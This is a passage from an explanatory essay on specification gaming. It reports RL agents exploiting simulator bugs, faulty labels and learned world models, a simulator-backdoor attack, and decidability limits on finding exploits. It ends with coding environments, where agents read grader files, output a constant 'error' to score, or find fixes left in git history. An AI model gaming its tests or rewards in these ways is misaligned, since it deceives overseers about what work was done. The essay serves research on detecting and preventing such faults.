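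Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the physics. The controllers were producing a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no force and no stress, and the controller received a perfect score. An unsigned 16-bit number, for example, rolls over to 0 when 1 is added to its largest value, 65,535. Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow, but numbers in the standard floating-point format overflow to infinity, so the code probably used whole numbers somewhere. To fix the fault, the force calculation should stop with an error when a result is too large to store.

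The scoring rule was sensible, and checking it would not have revealed the overflow, but a designer could have written a condition that caught it. Stopping an aircraft of mass m and speed v within a distance d takes an average force of mv²/2d. For 20,000 kg, 60 metres per second and 100 metres, that is 360,000 newtons. A reward program that gives no reward for stops with a peak force below this average would reject the false zero. But anyone who adds such a condition already suspects the simulator and is using the reward program to test it.

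Karl Sims had similar trouble in 1994 when he evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator used Euler's method, which calculates the next position and speed from the current ones. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. A mass on a spring with position x, speed v and frequency ω shows why fast movement causes errors. With a time step h, Euler's method gives

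x′ = x + hv and v′ = v − hω²x.

The energy is proportional to E = v² + ω²x², and substituting the new values gives E′ = (1 + h²ω²)E. A real frictionless spring keeps the same energy, but the simulated spring's energy grows by a fraction h²ω² at every step. If the spring vibrates ten times faster, that fraction is a hundred times larger. Sims's creatures also evolved to exploit a fault in the collision code, which threw them into the air when they knocked two corners of their own bodies together. After Sims patched these faults, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

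In a later project by Cheney and colleagues, soft robots could affect the simulator's time step, because the simulator saved computing time by using longer steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and their lowest cells could sink into the ground in a single long step before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with an upward force, and the robots used the added energy to vibrate quickly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated.

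### Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it with a simple evolution strategy. In each round, the algorithm made 798 copies of a network with 1.7 million parameters, added random noise to each, and had each play one game. It ranked the copies only by their game score, and the weighted average of the 50 best became the next network.

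Lehman and colleagues describe two bugs that the method exploited. In the first, which was already known, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it and gets points for the kill. The game does not deduct a life, so the player can do this repeatedly. In the second, the player finishes the first level with a particular sequence of moves. The game should then load the next level, but instead the platforms blink and the score keeps rising while the player hops about. The original developers had not known of this bug, though they had worked on a different version of the game.

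The best of three training runs averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Those figures fit a network that triggered the second bug in about a quarter of its games and scored nearly a million points each time. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Chrabaszcz and colleagues were comparing algorithms on a standard game, so they had no reason to fix the bug. They list the discovery of bugs among their contributions.

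As with CoastRunners, Bellman–Ford would detect a positive-reward cycle in the score but not show how an agent might exploit it. The designer could then have limited the reward for each level by writing the score as a reward machine. With that limit, the second bug would have earned the agent very little, because the game never leaves the first level.

### StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where agents had let enemy shields regenerate, is a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit in an army. Its first experiments without intermediate rewards gave no reward for damage, so agents could not gain reward by letting shields regenerate. The agents' rewards rose, and the researchers thought they were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the units running out of the area in which the agents controlled them. Outside that area,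 StarCraft's built-in AI took over, and it was good enough to win.

The researchers changed the code at the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over. Dharna and colleagues note that if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for the handover, the case would have counted as a flawed reward.

A reward machine for this task needs only two states and gives a reward of 1 on the label {*victory*}. Even a very careful review would find nothing wrong with it, and the label was true, because the team had won. The game engine and the software that connected it to the agents each behaved sensibly on its own. The fault came from combining them, because the researchers wanted to know whether the agents could win but measured whether the team won.

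### When the labels are false

In some cases, the agent gets its reward because the labelling function reports something that has not happened. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained agents to play Minecraft, first to imitate videos of human players and then with rewards for obtaining items. Players need some of these items to make others. For example, they make a crafting table out of wood, then use it to make a wooden pickaxe. The agents found that if they clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory before the crafting grid had filled, the item appeared in the inventory. They had spent no materials on it and could not use it, but the reward function counted it as obtained. Without a real crafting table, they could not make the pickaxe, and training stalled.

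Dharna and colleagues report that this did not happen with agents whose imitation training had focused on the first few minutes of human play. The researchers thought these agents already crafted items properly often enough to earn later rewards, which they would have lost with a phantom table. The improvement therefore came from changing the agent's training, and the fault in the game and the mistaken test for obtaining an item both remained.

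A reward machine for the chain would reward each item once and in order, and it would pass all four checks. However, Minecraft does not record the phantom items as crafting events, so the designer could have used the proposition *crafted* instead of *in inventory*. An equivalence check on the two versions would have returned a label with *in inventory* true and *crafted* false. The designer might well have dismissed this warning, because a player can also get an item by picking it up off the ground.

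NetHack is a text-based dungeon game from 1987. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) had agents search for a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between levels four and nine. To encourage exploration, they added a learned reward based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. The agents triggered the reward for finding the Oracle without leaving the first level. They hunted for a monster called a yellow mold and ate it, which makes the player hallucinate. The game then draws every monster as a different, randomly chosen monster at each step. When it eventually drew one next to the player as the Oracle, the reward function recorded a success. The agents scored a success in 40% of attempts this way, while earlier methods had often failed to reach the Oracle at all.

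NetHack was working as its developers intended, since hallucination is a normal part of the game. The fault lay entirely in the labelling function, which read the symbol on the screen rather than the character's identity. If the reward machine had required the proposition *level four or below* together with *Oracle*, the strategy would have been blocked on the first level. An agent could still have eaten a yellow mold on level four, but only after doing much more of the task.

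### Simulators that are themselves learned

An environment can be a learned world model instead of hand-written code. Such a model is a neural network that predicts what an environment will do next, and an agent can train on its predictions alone. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for a version of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. One network compressed each frame into a short vector, and a second predicted the next vector. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller entirely on these predictions.

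The agent got its high score partly by moving in a way that kept the monsters from shooting. It could also move so that a fireball disappeared while still forming. In the model, a fireball exists only as a prediction, and some sequences of movements led the network to stop predicting it. Such a strategy fails in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber also note that their controller could read the predicting network's internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

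The prediction network learned from recorded play, so it was accurate only for situations similar to the recordings. Training then favors policies whose scores the network overestimates. Suppose that 1,000 policies are equally good, and the network misjudges each one's score by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The policy that looks best will, on average, look about 32 points better than it is. This gap grows as training compares more policies.

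Unlike the aircraft simulator, the learned model had no faulty line of code to correct. Ha and Schmidhuber instead added randomness to its predictions, which makes any particular quirk of the model harder to exploit. Dharna and colleagues point out that researchers increasingly use learned models as training environments.

### Would checking the reward have helped?

Each case in the table is tested under the same assumption, that the designers had written the reward as a small reward machine, using the propositions they would naturally have chosen, and had run the four checks on it.

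| Exploit | Fault | Reward machine | Would checking it have revealed the exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | Agents could push themselves while off the ground | 1 per step with a hider in view | No |
| Ramps forced through walls | Contact physics | 1 per step with all hiders hidden | No |
| Running away forever | No edge to the floor | 1 per step with all hiders hidden | No |
| Aircraft braking | Force rolled over to zero | 1 for a stop with low stress | No |
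| Twitching swimmers | Errors in Euler's method | Reward for distance covered | No |
| Vibrating soft robots | Time step too long | Reward for distance covered | No |
| Q*bert | Game did not load the next level | Points for events in the game | In part: it warns of unlimited reward |
| StarCraft units leaving the area | Built-in AI took control | 1 for victory | No |
| Minecraft phantom items | Inventory glitch, and a label that accepted it | 1 per item, in order | No, unless it also used *crafted* |
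| NetHack hallucination | Label read the symbol on the screen | 1 for reaching the Oracle | No |
| Doom fireballs | Errors in the learned model | 1 per step survived | No |

This result partly reflects selection, because in most of these cases the environment or the labels were at fault. The six cases that Dharna and colleagues classify as flawed rewards are a fairer test. Checks would have flagged two of them, CoastRunners and the StarCraft agents that exploited regenerating shields. The other four rewards were a human's judgement of video clips, the difference between two agents' scores, a comparison of images, and a bonus for screens unlike any seen before. None of these would fit in a small reward machine, so the designers would have had to choose a different reward before they could check it.

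A single extra proposition in the reward program would have stopped the phantom items, the StarCraft handover and the runaway hiders. Such repairs are easier to check in a reward machine than in Python, which is a fair point in favor of restricted languages. But the designers learned which proposition they needed by watching a trained agent. In the StarCraft and NetHack cases, the reward figures looked like success until someone watched the agents.

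All of these faults were accidents. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes what a malicious simulator developer could do on purpose. Simulators such as MuJoCo typically receive actions and return states, while the user's own code computes the reward. The attacker in the study could neither see nor change the rewards, but could still implant a hidden behaviour by altering how the simulator responded to some actions. The agents performed normally until they encountered a chosen trigger, and the attack also worked when the researchers transferred an agent to a real robot. Restricting the reward language gives no protection against this attack, because the trained agent would have the implanted behaviour even if the user had proved every property of the reward program and run it exactly as written. Users also need a reason to trust the simulator's source.

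### A failed abstraction

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues argue in *Specification gaming*, a 2020 essay published by DeepMind, that treating these cases as a list of bugs to fix misses the underlying problem. They discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. In their view, the robot exploited a failure of abstraction. Its designer had a simplified picture of the physics, and the task made sense only if that picture was right. They therefore consider such cases relevant to the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs.

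The same can happen without a simulator. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a traffic-directing system whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. A sufficiently capable agent might find and exploit one. The designers may never have stated or even thought of this assumption. Krakovna and colleagues expect such omissions to become more common as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail. They therefore count the choice of training environment, along with the reward, as part of the task specification.

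On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a reader of DeepMind's version of the essay asked why anything else would matter if the reward perfectly captured the human concept of the task. Krakovna answered that someone would still have to implement that reward using correct assumptions about the environment. A perfect definition of a safe landing would not have helped Feldt, because the program calculated the force incorrectly.

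William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the change removed only one mistaken assumption, and the next result violated a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

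However, patching has also worked. Sims's creatures eventually swam and jumped by legitimate means. In the video game NERO, robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and let them walk up vertical walls. Once the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls. In a limited environment with few serious faults, repeated patching may be enough. The argument from failed abstraction is also too general to help a designer find the faults, since any failed design rests on some mistaken belief. It does explain why a designer cannot just list the false assumptions in advance and check them, since nobody has noticed the dangerous ones.

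How much a simulator exploit matters also depends on where people will use the agent. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* observes that the gap between simulation and reality prevents some of the worst exploits in robotics. A robot that relies on an error in simulated contact will fail on real hardware, and its designers will notice. In digital settings, most importantly coding, an agent can train in the same environment where it will work, so an exploit can keep working after training.

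### Agents as game testers

Game studios want to find these faults before players do. Human testers are expensive, and scripted test characters typically follow a navigation mesh, a map of the routes that designers expect players to take. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) used learning agents as testers at the studio Electronic Arts. In one test level, they left a wall without a collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. The scripted character kept to its map and never touched the wall. The learning agent explored the level fairly evenly at first, then learned to walk through the wall as a shortcut to the goal.

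The agent earned a positive reward for moving towards the goal and an equally large negative one for moving away. If the size of the reward is proportional to the change in distance, any trip that ends where it began earns a total of zero, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles, unlike in CoastRunners. This reward still led the agent through the wall, because the designers' intended route was the shortest only if all the walls were solid, which depended on the level rather than the reward.

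A second level had five areas where a player would get stuck, and all five could be identified from where the agents ran out of time. Navigation meshes rarely cover such areas because designers do not expect players to reach them. Bergdahl and colleagues argue that agents have an advantage in this work because they have no information about how people are meant to play. Speed is another advantage. Their system took about 30,000 actions per second, which they estimate equals 3,000 human players.

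Feldt drew a similar lesson from the aircraft controllers and then proposed using evolutionary algorithms to test software. For the designer of a reward machine, this kind of testing covers the part of the system that formal checks cannot. A designer could train an agent on the reward, watch what it does, repair the environment or the labels, and train again. The hide-and-seek researchers discovered in this way that their floor needed an edge.

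The method provides limited evidence of safety. Bergdahl and colleagues planted the missing collision mesh and the five traps themselves, in small test levels, so they knew what the agents ought to find. An agent has little reason to use a fault that does not increase its reward, and a different reward on the same level might lead it to a different fault. A stronger agent may also find exploits that a weaker one missed. Earlier algorithms trained in the same NetHack environment without finding the hallucination exploit. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that their agents found it because the language model's guidance led them to explore more of the game.

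## Does Turing-completeness explain the exploits?

The halting-problem argument shows that no algorithm can find every exploit in every environment. Researchers have also designed working computers out of video-game enemies and bouncing balls, which is good evidence that a game engine or a physical system can carry out any computation. But this does not imply that agents will always find unforeseen behaviour in such a system, or that its computing power is to blame for the exploits.

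### Computers made of game objects

The two-counter machine in the halting proof only needs to add 1 to each counter, subtract 1 from it and test it for zero. In 2014 Linus Hamilton built such counters in the puzzle game Braid by storing each number as a count of enemies in one place. *You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* (Demaine, Hall and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to a series of Nintendo platform games, using small walking enemies called Goombas.

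One of their counters, for the level-building game Super Mario Maker, is a platform that holds some number of Goombas. Mario, the player's character, can take three paths past it.

- On the adding path, Mario has to land on a switch that turns coins into solid bricks for a limited time. Goombas from a pipe normally fall through a floor of coins, but while the floor is solid they walk along it to a chamber with room for exactly one. When the bricks turn back into coins, that Goomba drops onto the platform.
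- On the subtracting path, Mario hits a brick from below, and a trampoline throws one Goomba off the platform. It lands on a row of spikes too long for a single jump, so Mario has to bounce off the Goomba to get across. If the counter was at zero, there is no Goomba to bounce off, and he dies.
- On the zero path, Mario jumps up through one end of the platform. If there are any Goombas on it, one is always standing at that end, and it kills him.

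The level has a fork between the subtracting path and the zero path wherever a program would test a counter. The player may choose either path, but Mario survives only if it matches the counter's value. A designer can join such paths with corridors to turn any counter machine into a level that a player can win if and only if the machine halts. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every level, whether a player can win it.

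The counting does not have to be exact. In the New Super Mario Bros. games, the gate that adds to a counter lets through one or two Goombas, and the designer cannot control which. Demaine and colleagues therefore store a number n on two platforms, one with at most 4n Goombas and the other with at least 4n, so that every test gives the correct result.

A universal machine, which can run any program if it starts with the right numbers, fits on one screen of New Super Mario Bros. Wii. It has eight counters and follows a 32-instruction design. The level would work fully only if the game had no timer and its pipes kept producing Goombas after eight were on screen. With the eight-Goomba limit, the eight counters can share the Goombas in only 12,870 ways. The counter machine therefore has at most 411,840 states across its 32 instructions, which a laptop can search almost instantly.

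Geller (2022) found the same dependence on an added feature in Baba Is You, a puzzle game where the player changes the rules by pushing word blocks. The game has finitely many kinds of object and allows at most six copies of an object on a tile. A level therefore has finitely many reachable states, so a search can decide whether a player can win it. Geller made the game undecidable by adding a two-tile-high hallway that extends infinitely to the right.

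The proof uses the Post correspondence problem, which can be played with dominoes. Each domino has a string of digits on top and another below, and the player has as many copies of each as they like. The question is whether some row of dominoes spells the same string along the top and the bottom. One of Geller's examples has these five:

| Domino | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 010 | 11 | 010 |
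| Bottom | 10 | 10 | 01 | 1 | 10 |

The row 1, 2, 1, 3, 3, 4 spells 10101001011 both times. No algorithm can determine for every set of five dominoes whether a matching row exists, because nobody can say in advance how long the row might need to be. In Geller's level, five buttons each add one domino's digits to the hallway as blocks of ice and lava, with the two materials swapped in the lower row. The player's last move pushes the rows together. Ice and lava destroy each other, so if the strings match, nothing is left and the player wins.

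### Billiards and fluids

Physical systems can store a program's memory in the digits of a position. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, did this with one ball on a flat table with fixed walls, where the ball never slows down and leaves each wall at the angle at which it arrived. The table imitates a Turing machine, which has a long tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of internal states. If tₙ is the symbol in cell n, either 0 or 1, the whole tape becomes one number:

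x = 2(t₀/3 + t₋₁/9 + t₁/27 + t₋₂/81 + …).

A tape with 1 in cells 0 and 1, and 0 everywhere else, is encoded as x = 2/3 + 2/27 = 20/27. The number must also encode the head's position, so each position gets its own scaled-down copy of the interval from 0 to 1. The copy for position 0 runs from 1/3 to 2/3, and the copy for position 1 runs from 7/9 to 8/9. With the head at cell 0, the ball crosses a marked line at 1/3 + 20/81 = 47/81. To move the head to cell 1, the table has to send the ball to (1/3)(47/81) + 2/3 = 209/243. Two parabolic walls with a shared focus can do this. The first reflects parallel paths through the focus, and the second makes them parallel again in a narrower beam.

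The table reads the tape using a wall made of many short straight pieces. Pieces above positions that encode a 0 in the current cell deflect the ball left, and the others deflect it right, into a different corridor. To write a new symbol, the table uses a slightly different angle that shifts the ball by the right amount. Each corridor leads back to the start of another, following the machine's program. The ball reaches a certain part of the edge if and only if the machine halts.

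For a head at cell k ≥ 0, the wall needs 2²ᵏ pieces for each symbol, each 3⁻⁽³ᵏ⁺²⁾ wide. If the interval from 0 to 1 is a metre long, cell 7 needs 16,384 pieces for each symbol, each about 10⁻¹¹ metres wide, a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom. The full table needs infinitely many pieces, and the ball has to start at exactly the right point.

Miranda and Ramos require the ball to carry out every step of the program. This excludes a trivial construction in which a designer who already knows whether the program halts builds a table that sends the ball to the exit or traps it. The designer would then have done the computing.

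Fluids can compute in a similar way. *Constructing Turing Complete Euler Flows in Dimension 3* (Cardona, Miranda and colleagues, 2020) describes a steady flow, without viscosity, on a three-dimensional sphere. A particle carried by the fluid repeatedly crosses a disk, and its crossing point changes each time as the tape of a Turing machine would. To make this flow a solution of the equations for fluid motion, the researchers had to choose a special way of measuring distance on part of the sphere. A later construction works in ordinary space but needs infinite energy, as Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas acknowledge in *Towards a Fluid Computer* (2024). They left open whether a viscous fluid could do the same. Miranda has since co-written a 2026 paper whose title refers to Turing-complete steady states for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity.

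| System | Where the unlimited memory is | What the construction assumes |
|---|---|---|
| New Super Mario Bros. Wii | Goombas in each counter | No timer, and no limit of eight Goombas |
| Baba Is You | Blocks in the hallway | An endless hallway |
| Billiard table | Digits of the ball's position | Exact positions and infinitely many bends in the walls |
| Fluid on a sphere | Digits of a particle's position | No viscosity and a specially chosen geometry |
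| Fluid in ordinary space | Position of a particle | No viscosity and infinite energy |

### Every real simulator is finite

Every documented simulator exploit happened on a computer with finite memory. Strictly speaking, none of those environments was Turing-complete, so Turing-completeness cannot have caused the exploits. Finite memory also makes every reachability question about these environments decidable in principle.

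Q*bert agents play on an emulated Atari 2600, which is about as small as a real environment gets. It has 128 bytes of working memory, or 1,024 bits, which can hold 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸) different contents. A computer that had checked 10¹⁸ of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10³⁵. Most of these contents probably never occur in any game, but working out which ones do requires answering the reachability question.

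Checking whether one state of the Atari's memory can lead to another takes surprisingly little memory. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023) uses a standard method for searching a finite graph without storing it. To find out whether state A can lead to state B in at most 2ᵗ steps, the program tries every possible midpoint C and checks whether A can lead to C, and C to B, in at most 2ᵗ⁻¹ steps each. It makes those checks the same way, down to single steps. For the Atari, there are about 1,024 levels of checks, and each level stores only a few states of 1,024 bits, so the whole search would fit in about 400 kilobytes. However, the number of computing steps could have more than 300,000 digits, because the program doesn't store earlier results and has to recompute them.

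PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The hardest of these are PSPACE-complete, which means that every problem in PSPACE can be efficiently translated into any one of them. Nobody knows a fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

Modern simulators have far more possible states than the Atari. In the physics engine MuJoCo, describing one freely moving box takes 13 numbers: three for its position, four for its orientation and six for its velocities. At 64 bits each, that is 832 bits, so two boxes already have more possible states than the Atari's memory. The finite-memory argument shows that these environments are not undecidable, but it doesn't give designers a method that would finish in time.

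### What noise changes

Real physical systems are also never exact. The billiard computer fails even if the ball is off by less than an atom's width. Many people who verify control systems have long suspected that undecidability comes only from assuming perfect precision and would disappear in any realistic system.

Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani proved a version of this in 2001. Blanc (2026) defines robustness in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*. A system moves from x to f(x) at every step, and noise of size ε can push it to any point within ε of f(x). The system is robust if it can get from x to y without noise whenever, for every ε above zero, it can get from x to within ε of y with noise of size ε.

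For a robust system in a bounded region, a program can settle whether x leads to y by running two searches side by side.

1. It follows the exact system from x, and answers yes if it arrives at y.
2. It takes ε = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. Each time, it cuts the region into cells smaller than ε and draws an arrow between two cells if the noisy system might move from one to the other. It then searches this finite graph, and answers no if there is no route to y.

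One of the two searches always gives the answer. If x leads to y, the first search eventually stops. If x does not lead to y, robustness guarantees that this remains true under some level of noise, so the second search stops once the cells are small enough.

Blanc and Bournez then considered systems whose reachability stays the same under noise of size 2⁻ᵠ⁽ⁿ⁾, where n is the number of digits needed to write down the two points and q is a polynomial. Under some further conditions on f, reachability in these systems is in PSPACE. Blanc proved that it can also be as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so it is PSPACE-complete. The number of digits that survive the noise has the same role as the amount of memory in a computer. Robust physics, like the Atari, is therefore decidable but possibly very hard.

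Under the theorem, robustness is sufficient for decidability, but many simple systems are not robust in this sense. For example, if nothing in a system ever moves, reachability is trivial because each point leads only to itself. But with any noise, however small, the system can drift from any point to any other over enough steps, so it is not robust.

Other definitions give other answers. In *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*, Bournez and Campagnolo (2009) describe several.

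- Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that bounded random noise reduces a large class of analogue machines to finite-state machines, provided that the machine has to give the right answer with a probability clearly above one half.
- Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin required in 2000 that a system which accepts one path must also accept all paths close to it. The main questions about systems that mix discrete and continuous change were still undecidable.
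- Daniel Graça, Manuel Campagnolo and Jorge Buescu proved in 2007 that certain differential equations can simulate any Turing machine in spite of small errors, if the quantities in them can grow without limit.

The last result works for the same reason as the inexact Mario counters. A system with unlimited room can keep its possible states far enough apart that errors don't matter, but in a bounded region the states must get ever closer together. The survey of fluid computers by Cardona and colleagues cites a proof that no system in a bounded, closed space can be both Turing-complete and robust. Bournez and Campagnolo conclude that there is no agreed model of realistic noise, so the general suspicion is neither proved nor refuted.

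For reinforcement learning, these results apply to robots more than to simulators. A digital simulator without deliberate randomness gives exactly the same result every time it runs the same actions from the same state, so an agent can learn to depend on its smallest quirks. Enough noise to ruin the billiard computer would leave an exploit like box surfing unaffected, because a seeker can drag a box along even when standing a millimetre off centre on it.

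### Weird machines

Security research connects exploits with computation more carefully, through the concept of weird machines, which are unintended computers that attackers program with crafted input. Thomas Dullien formally defined the concept in 2017, in *Weird Machines, Exploitability, and Provable Unexploitability*.

Dullien starts from the finite-state machine that the programmer wanted to build. The actual program imitates this machine on a general-purpose processor, which has many more possible states. Dullien calls a processor state sane if it represents a state of the intended machine, transitory if the processor passes through it between sane states, and weird otherwise. A bug or hardware fault can put the processor in a weird state, where it keeps running the same code on data the code's author never expected. The attacker's inputs then work as the instructions of a new machine.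 To exploit the program, the attacker has to reach a weird state and choose inputs that break a security property the intended machine would have kept.

Dullien's main example is a program that stores secrets and releases each one only to someone who gives the right password. The attacker may flip one bit of the program's memory, choosing which bit and when. In one version of the program, each record contains the memory address of the next, and an attacker who changes an address can make the program release a secret without the right password. The other version keeps its records in a plain array, and Dullien proves that the flipped bit gives the attacker almost no advantage. Both versions do the same job on the same kind of processor and differ only in how the programmer arranged the data, so the processor's computing power cannot explain why only one of them is exploitable.

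The second Q*bert bug fits Dullien's account well, because the agent collected points in a state between levels that the developers hadn't planned. This weird machine was very limited. As far as anyone reported, it only added to the score, which was all the agent needed.

Box surfing fits Dullien's definition less well. The physics engine applied the rules for grabbing and pushing exactly as the programmers wrote them, and never entered a corrupted state. The behaviour was unintended only relative to the game the researchers had in mind, which they had never written down as a machine. Dullien's definition applies only where there is such a description to compare the program with. Password systems usually have one, at least informally, but a designer who asks for "hide-and-seek with boxes" may not.

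### An exploit in 208 states

A small model can reproduce the fault in the aircraft braking simulator, where a large force rolled over to zero. A cart starts at speed 12. At each step, the agent chooses a whole-number braking force from 0 to 16, and the speed falls by that amount, but not below 0. The simulator stores each force in four bits, so 16 becomes 0, and it records the largest stored force so far as the peak. The reward machine gives 1 when the cart has stopped and the recorded peak is at most 3.

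| Run | Forces applied | Forces recorded | Speed after each step | Reward, with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9, 6, 3, 0 | 0.73 |
| Exploit | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy is to slam on the brakes. The speed has 13 possible values and the recorded peak has 16, so the environment has at most 208 states. Each state has 17 actions, so there are at most 3,536 transitions, and a program can list them all in a fraction of a second. The braking exploit exists even though every reachability question about this environment is decidable and easy to answer.

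A designer could find the exploit by asking whether the agent applies a force above 3 in any run that earns the reward. The search would immediately return the run with a single force of 16. If the designer asked about the recorded force instead, the search would miss the exploit, even though that question is also decidable.

To build the opposite case, we repair the cart by recording forces in five bits, which can hold any number up to 31. We then add a two-counter machine with unlimited counters, which runs in separate memory and doesn't affect the cart or the reward. The combined environment is Turing-complete, and no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the counter machine will halt. But we can easily prove that the agent cannot earn the reward by braking hard, because every recorded force now equals the force applied. Turing-completeness is therefore neither necessary nor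 sufficient for this exploit.

The known simulator exploits look much more like the cart than like the Mario computer. The aircraft controllers needed one number to overflow, and the box surfers needed a rule that let agents push themselves while off the ground. A short list of rules explains each exploit without invoking universal computation, and even an environment with very little computational power could contain those rules.

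Turing-completeness explains why nobody can write a checker that finds exploits in every environment. It does not make any particular environment impossible to check. Mario games are undecidable in general, for example, but it is still possible to prove that a player can finish the first level.

Computing power could plausibly still matter indirectly, because an environment rich enough to compute anything has more rules that can interact in unexpected ways. But the problem would then be the number of interacting rules and states, and that problem is already severe in finite environments. The puzzle game Sokoban has the same pushing rules as the box-and-door grid but more boxes, and deciding whether a level is solvable is PSPACE-complete. Ten boxes on an open 20 by 20 grid have about 10²² arrangements, counting the player's position, compared with 1,260 for one box on the 6 by 6 grid.

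Restricting an environment can therefore make exploits easier to check for, but it may not remove them. If the environment is weak enough, and also small or regular enough for the search to finish, a program can find every run that breaks a stated rule, or prove that there is none. Removing Turing-completeness alone achieves very little, since the Atari never had it and its games still contained exploits.

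## What happens when the environment is a working computer?

Game emulators and physics engines simulate a small world, but a language model learning to program trains inside a general-purpose computer with a command line, a file system and sometimes a network connection. Its reward is usually 1 if a set of tests passes and 0 if not, which even a very weak reward language can express. Coding environments therefore show how useful a trivial reward rule is when the agent can run any program.

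### How a coding environment is built

A language model only reads and writes text, so developers wrap it in ordinary code called a harness to make it an agent. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how the two work together. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a command.

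Many tasks come from public software projects whose history contains both a bug and its fix. Developers turn a bug and its fix into an environment in four steps.

1. They copy the project's repository, which holds its code and its history, and wind it back to the snapshot before the repair, called the base commit.
2. They place it in a container, an isolated Linux system with the compilers and libraries that the project needs.
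3. They write a task description, usually from the original bug report.
4. They hold back a set of tests that fail at the base commit and pass once someone has fixed the bug. When the agent finishes, they run these tests on its version of the code.

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) trained models with 27 billion parameters on tasks of this kind. When the task is to add a feature, the model earns a reward of 1 if tests show that the new feature works and the old ones still do, and 0 otherwise. As a reward machine, this rule needs two states and one proposition, *passed*. A computer can verify instantly that the total reward never exceeds 1 and that no cycle gives reward.

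All the complexity is in the layers below. The tests serve as the labelling function, turning the final state of the code into the fact *passed*. They are programs themselves, and they have to run the agent's program to produce a result. The environment layer is the container and anything the agent can reach from it. In one evaluation, Zhang and colleagues gave each container 48 GiB of memory, about 400 million times as much as the Atari 2600 has.

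Git, the standard system for recording a project's history, also keeps later commits when a repository is reset to an earlier one. It stores each commit as a snapshot linked to the one before it, and a branch is only a named pointer to a commit. Resetting moves the pointer back, but the later commits stay on disk until Git clears them out, by default after a grace period. An environment that appears to date from before the repair may therefore still contain it.

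### The Avalon-M1 audit

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how environments fail during training. The researchers trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work in teams of up to nine copies, across 147 environments. Of these, 48 concerned software, and the rest covered subjects such as finance, science, health care and games. The researchers audited the environments before and throughout the run. They first found many types of fault from the agents' behaviour rather than from code review.

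Every one to three days, the researchers took between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions and checked them in four ways:

- They looked for events that should never happen, such as a session with two final results.
- They counted the sessions lost to technical failures.
- They searched the agents' commands, and the output, for signs of known exploits, such as attempts to read the grader's files.
- They looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, and rebuilt the three best submissions in each environment to see what they really did.

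Identical scores across sessions usually mean that a constant answer earns credit. In one environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers can run. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended at exactly 28.74 points. A program that printed "error" for every input earned that score, which was 75% of the best honest result.

By the end of the run, Zarov and colleagues had merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, many of them unrelated to reward hacking. In 49 repositories they repaired failures that ended sessions early, and in 34 they repaired broken tasks or grading errors. The counts mix software with other subjects, and one repository can appear in several categories, so they show how widespread each fault was but not its share of the faults in coding environments. The audit was also more likely to find exploits that the researchers already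 knew how to search for.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

A weak test suite passes code that does not do the task. The container behaves as intended and the tests run correctly, but the tests check less than the designers wanted, so the fault is in the reward.

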